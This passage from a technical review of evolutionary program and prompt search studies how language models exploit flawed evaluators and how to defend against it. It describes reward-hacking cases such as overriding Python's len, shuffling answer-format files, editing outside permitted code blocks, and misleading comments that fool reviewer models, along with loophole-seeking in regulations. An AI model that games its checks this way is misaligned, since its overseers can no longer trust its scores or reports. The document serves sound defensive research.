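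The circle-packing experiment is the most direct comparison of stronger and weaker models in program search. Ishibashi and colleagues' checker flagged 7.8% of candidates from GPT-5.2-Codex as exploits in one condition and 16.6% in another, but none from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The checker was the weaker model, so it may have missed some exploits or flagged legitimate programs. But the weaker model's top-scoring results were plausible packings even with the check off. The result fits the view that more capable models exploit more, but it comes from one task and two models from the same company.

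*Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains models to do machine learning engineering, reports the opposite pattern. Exploits were a particular problem in the smaller models of its early experiments. Typically, the model shuffled the contents of the sample file that shows the answer format and submitted the result. Rewards stayed very low, so this was a crude way to get some reward from a task the model couldn't do.

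Models of similar ability can also differ in how often they exploit flaws. Of Thaman's 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks, 88.5%, and used no exploits. OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% but exploited flaws in 11.8% of runs. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model but were trained differently after that, and their exploit rates were 0.6% and 13.9%. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, but it almost never copied the exploits in Hu and colleagues' examples.

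Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits. The typical honest solution went from 12 steps to 23, and the exploit rate rose in all 13 models. It rose from 13.9% to 22.3% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.2% in Claude Opus 4.5, though the Opus increase, taken alone, could be chance. Models therefore seem more likely to use an exploit when the honest solution is hard for them, which would also explain the behavior of the small models in *Frontis-MA1*.

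The two claims about common sense can both be true if one is about a model's ability and the other is about its behavior. A model's knowledge determines which exploits it can write, while its training and the difficulty of the task affect whether it writes them.

### Finding loopholes in regulations

The June 2026 study by Liu and colleagues uses old versions of real regulations to compare evolution with other ways of using the same model. The model wrote strategies to get a high score, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model worked out what each strategy would achieve. The researchers counted how many of the loopholes that regulators later closed appeared among the strategies, and had a model rate the strategies from 1 to 4 for feasibility and severity.

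| Method | Known loopholes found | Strategies that matched a known loophole | Feasibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 53.8% | 84.3% | – | – |
| Repeated prompting with a list of closed loopholes | 42.8% | 79.3% | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Evolution (EvoPrompt) | 53.4% | 78.7% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Evolution found no more of the known loopholes than independent sampling did, but it found them sooner. Its first strategy matched 43% of them, compared with 34% for independent samples. Its strategies had the highest severity but the lowest feasibility, which Liu and colleagues attribute to invented details about the institutions. When all the strategies faced a shared, growing list of new rules, many of those from evolution stopped working after a few rounds, while the loopholes from reinforcement learning kept working longer.

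Reinforcement learning did not do best in every test. On 20 invented regulations with planted loopholes, evolution and reinforcement learning each found about 52% of the loopholes. On versions of those regulations set in fictional worlds, independent sampling found 61%, evolution 59% and reinforcement learning 52%.

The frozen model could evidently write many of these strategies without any optimization. The real loopholes had appeared in news reports and policy documents, so some of the "rediscoveries" may have been reproduced from training data. In the airline case, one strategy from reinforcement learning matched nine of the ten known loopholes. It combined familiar advice, such as buying a ticket with a connection in the desired city and skipping the final flight.

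When the researchers asked the model outright for weaknesses in the rules, it often refused, but it almost never refused when they asked it to maximize a score under the same rules. When they later asked it to review loopholes found by reinforcement learning, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. A model can therefore propose a strategy that it would refuse to supply if the request were worded differently, and it often doesn't recognize the strategy as a loophole.

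### Is the search an adversary?

A selection loop can produce results that look adversarial, even though it doesn't choose actions in order to defeat a check, as an adversary does. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each successful loophole led to a new rule against it. Over 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, later strategies often kept the old mechanism and changed the wording to comply with the new rule. Selection alone could produce the same pattern, because the rule removes strategies that use the old wording and leaves the others.

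The proposer may already tend to exploit tasks before the search begins. Taylor, Chua and colleagues, in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, trained models on examples of harmless exploits in low-stakes tasks. The models then exploited new kinds of task, and in some cases they also misbehaved in ways unrelated to exploits. A proposer trained this way could produce exploits during a search. The search would not strengthen this tendency in a frozen model, but it would preserve and copy the resulting exploits.

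Knowing whether a model wrote an exploit deliberately or by accident helps predict how it will behave on other tasks, because a deliberate exploit may reflect a general tendency, while a slip in one line of code is little evidence of one. The distinction matters little to someone who only wants a correct program, since the program is equally useless in both cases.

Selection also fails to remove properties that don't affect the score. The useless branches in FunSearch's packing rule are a harmless example. In principle, the same could happen with a security weakness that the evaluator never tests. Suppose each edit adds the weakness to 2% of the programs that lack it and removes it from 0.5% of those that have it. After many rounds, its share settles at:

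```
0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 80%
```

If the proposer adds the weakness more often than it removes it, most programs would end up with it even though selection never favoured it. The weakness could spread faster if it happened to be in the parent of an important improvement, because later programs would inherit both. This is a theoretical argument rather than an experimental result, and whether the assumption about the proposer holds would depend on the model.

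### Reading the evolved text

Evolved programs and prompts are text that people can read, unlike the weights of a neural network. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* applies this point to GEPA. Because GEPA leaves the model frozen, anything learned during the search must be in the prompt. If an exploit raises the score, the optimized prompt should contain instructions for it, probably in plain English. In the paper's experiments on tasks with exploitable rewards, the optimized prompts did describe the exploits clearly. Deleting those passages improved the model's behavior and kept the legitimate gains.

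This is encouraging for exploits that the optimizer puts into words, but a prompt can also bring out a tendency the model already has. An instruction to make every test pass, whatever it takes, might lead some models to alter the tests, even though the instruction doesn't mention doing so. A prompt's effect also isn't always apparent from its words. Few readers would guess that trivia about honey and dolphins could make a model's maths scores collapse.

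*PREFPO*, which introduces a competing prompt optimizer, found that existing methods could make prompts 14.7 times as long as the originals or fill 34% of them with repetition. It also describes "prompt hacking", in which an optimizer writes prompts that game the evaluation criteria. This affected 86% of prompts from TextGrad and 37% from the new method, even though the new method produces tidier prompts.

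Programs are hard to review when a run produces so many. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, an AlphaEvolve run can produce tens of thousands of long programs. The mathematicians in their study could read short summaries written by a model, but these gave only a vague idea of each program's strategy. One participant could not tell whether a result was "a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy".

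The code is better evidence of an exploit than the model's account of the code. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the tricks were visible in the submitted programs even when they were missing from the model's reasoning. A reader who knows what to look for can find a command that ends the tests early, but a comment that gives a plausible reason for the command may mislead them.

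## Protecting the evaluator

People can't read every program a long search produces, so most protections against exploits are automatic. Some are exact checks that accept only answers with a stated property. Others rely on a sample of test cases or a model's judgment, and let some exploits through.

### Exact arithmetic

AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication records depend on sums of simple terms that must equal a fixed table of numbers. A numerical optimizer only approximates such a sum. An evaluator that accepts a small error can be exploited, because some tables can be approximated arbitrarily closely with fewer terms than an exact sum needs.

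A smaller problem of the same kind is to write x²y as a combination of cubes. An exact answer needs three:

```
x²y = ((x + y)³ - (x - y)³ - 2y³) / 6
```

Two cubes can come as close as desired if ε is small enough:

```
((x + εy)³ - x³) / (3ε) = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3
```

At x = y = 1 and ε = 0.001, the second formula gives about 1.001 instead of 1. An evaluator that tolerated an error of 0.01 would report an impossible record of two cubes, and a search that rewards using fewer terms would favour that formula.

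AlphaEvolve's evaluator avoided this by rounding every number in a solution to the nearest integer or half-integer. A product of three such numbers is a multiple of 1/8, which a computer can store without error, so the evaluator can check whether the sum equals the table exactly. The trick with ε fails because 0.001 rounds to zero. Rounding takes almost no computation, but it misses exact solutions that need other numbers, such as 1/3.

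Exact reasoning can also cover the gaps between test points. The function 0.1 + sin(20πx) passed a test for negative values at every multiple of 0.1, although it falls to −0.9 in between. Its slope never exceeds 20π, or about 63. A function that steep could fall by about 3.1 between test points 0.1 apart, so passing the test does not rule out negative values there. If the points were 0.003 apart and the function was at least 0.1 at each one, it could not be negative anywhere. This takes about 30 times as many points, and someone has to prove the limit on the slope.

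### Formal proof

AlphaEvolve's construction of Kakeya sets had to work for infinitely many primes, but the evaluator could test only some of them. A formula that failed at a larger prime could have scored as well as a correct one. Deep Think's proof covered all the primes in question, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Lean would have rejected the proof if AlphaEvolve's formula had been wrong or Deep Think's argument had contained a gap, so the researchers had to trust only Lean's checker and the statement of the theorem.

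In that case the proof came after the search, but in Google DeepMind's November 2026 work on quantum algorithms, proof is part of the evaluation. As Kohli describes it, agents write each program to meet a formal specification and prove both its correctness and its resource use, so a measurement error can't make a program look more efficient than it is. Besides the gains in arithmetic and fusion research, the agents improved simulations for photochemistry by a factor of 8 and for drug metabolism by a factor of 2.5.

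In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions. The computer checks these lines, so nobody needs to read them, but people still need to read the statement they prove.

A proof guarantees the stated property, which may differ from the intended one. Suppose the specification for copying data between cloud providers requires only that no connection exceeds its capacity and that the program reports its cost correctly. A program that sends nothing could be validly proved to meet both conditions. The specification also has to require that all the data arrive. Without this condition, the program that left data unsent to cut costs would have passed a formal check.

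Formal proof thus moves the risk from the program to the specification. This is usually an improvement, because a specification can be much shorter than the programs and people can review it once, before the search begins. The search must not be able to change the specification. Lean lets a file declare assumptions without proving them, so the evaluator has to reject any proof that adds its own assumptions.

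When the task is to improve something that already works, the old version can serve as the specification. AlphaEvolve's simplified chip circuit had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that it still functioned correctly (Google DeepMind, 2025). A circuit that gives the same output as the old one for every input can't omit any of the old one's functions, although it will also keep any mistakes.

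### Limits on editing

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files. One response is to let the model change only a marked block of code, but this can also prevent real improvements. AlphaEvolve, for example, did worse on matrix multiplication when it could change only one function.

Narrowing the block of code that the model can edit doesn't always worsen results. In the cache experiments by Poudel and colleagues, the model could at first edit both the formula that scores tokens and the code that selects them, and a 500-round search reached 73.4. After the researchers restricted the block to the scoring formula, another 500-round search reached 90.1. But they had also rewritten the starting program to make more useful measurements available in the block, so the narrower limit may explain little of the improvement.

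A limit on which code may be edited protects the evaluator only if software enforces it. OpenEvolve did not enforce the limit in the long cache search. One edit outside the editable block produced the exploit that kept every token, and another cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5. Poudel and colleagues recommend stating the limit in the prompt and also rejecting any edit outside the block. The editing tool in *HarnessTTT* (2026) accepts changes only to the editable block.

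An enforced limit would have stopped the exploit in the long search, but not in the earlier series, because there the model was allowed to edit the selection code. The researchers' repair to the evaluator covers both cases by requiring a policy to return exactly k different tokens, all from the text, and treating any other output as invalid. The repaired evaluator does not require an exact count from policies that keep text in whole chunks, so for those policies it depends more on protecting the selection code.

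Restricting which code the search can edit doesn't stop a program from interfering with the evaluator when it runs. AlphaEvolve could not edit its evaluation function, yet one candidate changed what Python's `len` function returned. A stronger protection is to run the candidate in a separate process, have it write its answer as plain numbers, and score those numbers where the candidate's code can't affect the scoring.

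Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a strict version of this approach in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*. In their system, DuoArchitect, agents design prefetchers, the parts of a processor that predict which data a program will need and load it in advance. Each agent can freely change its private copy of the processor simulator. When it submits a design, the system takes a snapshot that the agent can't alter and compiles it with a clean copy of the simulator, so the agent's changes to its private copy can't affect the official score. This happens in a container without network access. The system rejects designs that read the simulator's private data, open files, start other processes or exceed the storage limits, as well as copies of eight published designs.

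Even so, the best design gets around one of the rules. The contest that supplied the task doesn't let a prefetcher directly change which data the cache will discard next. The evolved design requests data that are already in the cache, which makes the cache treat them as recently used and keep them longer. Kon and colleagues present this as an invention. It could also count as an exploit, depending on the purpose of the rule and on whether a real chip would respond to such requests the same way. A check for forbidden operations can't settle the question, because every request is legal.

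### Rejection and partial credit

Cheng and colleagues argue that correctness is easy to check in many computer systems problems. For example, an evaluator can confirm that a load balancer schedules every task or that a router forwards every packet. But the exploits they found show that someone still has to write the check. ShinkaEvolve lets only correct programs become parents, while OpenEvolve has no such rule. Across 20 combinations of task and model, OpenEvolve had the best result in nine and ShinkaEvolve in eight. The rule therefore did not obviously worsen results, though the systems also differ in other ways.

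Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises AlphaEvolve users to test whether a program is safe to run, then whether it is correct, and only then how well it performs. It suggests giving programs that fail a score such as −10,000, which it says also works as a penalty for reward hacking. The penalty should replace the program's score rather than be subtracted from it. The circle-packing exploit in the experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues scored more than ten billion, so subtracting 10,000 would have left it far ahead of every valid packing.

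The same guide recommends partial credit, because if two failed programs get the same score, the search has no basis for favoring the one that is closer to working. A program that passes four of five tests should get 0.8. According to the guide, even strict requirements can become penalties that shrink as a program gets closer to meeting them.

Such penalties subtract points for breaking a rule but don't disqualify the program. If leaving a file unsent saves 3 points and the penalty is 2, the best-scoring program will send no files. The penalty has to be larger than anything the program could gain by breaking the rule, and the final result should still have to meet every requirement.

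A mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for the smallest number of planes that together cut every edge of a shape. The score gave AlphaEvolve too little guidance, so the mathematician asked about giving partial credit, but pointed out that cutting 99% of the edges is very different from cutting them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a fairly high penalty for each missed edge. The search could then pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

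### Held-out tests and corrected evaluators

A held-out test can reveal a candidate that fits only the cases used in the search. DuoArchitect's agents worked with 131 of 610 recorded single-processor workloads, and with 14 or 15 of 483 combinations in which four processors share a cache. Kon and colleagues held out the rest and automatically removed the held-out results from the agents' prompts and notes. On a simulated machine with small caches, the best design was 14.0% faster than the baseline on the 14 combinations used in the search and 12.0% faster on the 469 new ones. Overfitting therefore seems to explain at most a small part of the gain.

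New data don't help detect an exploit if the same flawed code scores them. A cache policy that deletes nothing will score well on any text, and a list that reports a false length will report one for any problem. Detecting these exploits requires a different evaluator.

*AgentDiscover* (2026) shows how much a repair can change. It compares five search systems on a signal processing task, using both the original evaluator and a version with its vulnerabilities corrected:

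| System | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| EvoX | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.817 | 0.764 |
| CORAL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.926 | 0.795 |

Correcting the evaluator shrank AgentDiscover's lead over the second-best system from 0.103 to 0.016. OpenEvolve's score rose, so the correction did more than remove inflated scores, and the figures don't show how much of each change came from exploits. But anyone who compared the systems using the original evaluator would have greatly overestimated the differences between them.

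### Review by a second model

A model can review the evaluator before the search starts. When mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a critique agent reviewed their evaluators using a list of loopholes that the AlphaEvolve team had collected during development. The mathematicians could also run the starting program in a sandbox and look at its scores and pictures before committing to a search that might take days. Bäuerle and colleagues found the agent effective against common exploits, but they give no catch rate, and other exploits still appeared often. The review needs only one pass per experiment and leads to a better evaluator, but it has to anticipate exploits that no candidate has produced yet.

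In Vesper, which Ishibashi and colleagues introduced in May 2026, a second agent reads a program's code after the evaluator scores it. The agent decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring, and programs it flags as exploits can't become parents.

The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles, with two runs of 40 million tokens for each condition. They varied the model, whether they used the reviewer, and whether agents could search a database of earlier attempts. The reviewer was always GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. In runs without the reviewer, they left out scores above 3 when reporting the best packing.

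| Model writing the programs | Database | Best score with reviewer | Best score without | Programs per run with reviewer | Programs per run without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 568 | 742 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 | 452 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 87 | 90 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 101 | 110 |

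Ishibashi and colleagues write that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but in these figures that model's best score was the same in one case and lower in the other. Its searches with a reviewer also produced about a quarter fewer programs, because reviewing used part of the token budget. For the weaker model, the reviewer flagged nothing and the best scores were lower. With two runs per condition, some of these differences could be due to chance.

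The paper doesn't report how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many legitimate programs it flagged. With the stronger model, the reviewer flagged about twice the share of programs in runs with the database as in runs without it. Agents may have picked up tricks from earlier attempts, but two runs are too few to tell.

Circle packing also has a simple exact check. An evaluator can test all 325 pairs of circles for overlap and confirm that each circle lies inside the square. A reviewing agent would be more valuable for tasks without such a check, but its mistakes are also hardest to notice in those tasks.

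### When the check decides what survives

The search also optimizes against any check that decides which candidates survive. Every candidate that survives an exact check has the property being checked, but if the check makes mistakes, the search can accumulate candidates that benefit from those mistakes.

Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of exploits, never flags an honest program, and makes each decision independently. The chance that at least one of n exploits gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

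| Exploits reviewed | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one gets through | 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99.4% |

If 1% of the programs in a search of 10,000 are exploits, the reviewer will see about 100 exploits and will almost certainly miss at least one. If exploits score higher than legitimate programs, a missed exploit will also rank first.

The outcome depends on why the reviewer missed the exploit. If it was chance, the reviewer will catch 95% of the exploit's offspring, and a second review of the original would probably catch it too. But the reviewer may miss one particular kind of exploit every time, such as those with a convincing comment. The offspring inherit the comment, so the reviewer misses 100% of the exploits in this lineage, although neither the reviewer nor the trick has changed. A second review by the same model would not help.

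Now suppose the reviewer sees only the winner at the end of the search. The search selected the winner on score alone, so it has not favoured exploits that this reviewer misses. If the winner is an exploit, the reviewer still has a 95% chance of catching it. But by then the search may have used most of its compute on exploits.

A final check also loses its independence if people keep using it, because it becomes another round of selection. If a user reruns the search each time the reviewer rejects a winner, and every run ends in an exploit, there is a 51% chance that the reviewer will have accepted one after 14 runs.

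It therefore makes sense to use one check during the search and save a different one for the end. The second check helps most if it fails in different ways from the first. For example, a misleading comment may cause two language models to make the same mistake, but it doesn't affect a test that counts the tokens in a cache.

Telling the proposer why a candidate failed can help it correct the fault, but can also help it get around the check. If it sees only that the candidate was removed, it learns little about the check. Google Cloud's guide recommends recording the reason for each failure for people to study later, and notes that AlphaEvolve does not use this information to guide the search.

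### Evaluators that the agents build

Some systems also search for a cheaper evaluator. DuoArchitect is based on DuoDiscover, a framework from October 2026 in which agents develop solutions and fast tests for them together. Kon and colleagues call these tests yardsticks. A full evaluation of one prefetcher takes more than a day, so the system evaluates designs in three stages:

| Evaluator | Time per design | Designs tested | What the result decides |
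|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick built by an agent | 1 second to 34 minutes | About 19,800 | Whether the agent submits the design |
| Fixed search set | 2 to 3.6 hours | 1,521 | Whether the design survives |
| Full official set | 25 to 28.5 hours | 22 | The reported result |

The researchers first used eight published prefetchers to check whether the search set could stand in for the full one. Shorter simulations ranked 26 of the 28 pairs of prefetchers in the same order as full-length ones. Using fewer workloads instead preserved the order of only 21 pairs and changed which prefetcher ranked first. This is good evidence for shortening the simulations, although evolved designs might behave differently from the published ones.

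The agents were less careful with their own yardsticks. They started from a template with 56 workloads, which ran three times as fast as the search set and put 86% of pairs in the same order. They then made their own versions, using 202 settings in all. Yardsticks with 16 to 20 workloads were 26 times as fast and ordered 77% of pairs correctly. Those with six or fewer ordered 50% correctly, no better than chance. About 80% of the recorded comparisons came from yardsticks with 15 workloads or fewer.

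Kon and colleagues say that poor yardsticks "cannot hurt the run", because only the search set decides which designs survive. This is mostly right about exploits, since a design that exploits a yardstick gains only a submission to the search set. But a yardstick that is no better than chance also rejects good designs, and nobody finds out what they would have scored. To limit the damage, the system returns each agent to the 56-workload template at the start of every 24-hour step.

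The risk would be much greater if the agent's own tests decided which designs survived. An agent that controls both a design and its test can raise the score by making the test easier. It could do this by accident if it dropped slow workloads on which the design happens to do badly.

*Janus* (2026) gives its lightweight evaluators a larger role. It fits them to real results, then uses them to score programs provisionally and choose which ones to send for real evaluation. After each batch of real results, it refits the leading evaluators and updates outdated provisional scores. It judges the evaluators mainly by the quality of the programs they select, so one that rewards an exploit should lose influence once the real scores arrive. Until then, the exploit could still affect the search. If the real evaluator has the same flaw, its results won't expose the exploit, and the lightweight evaluators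 may learn to favour it.
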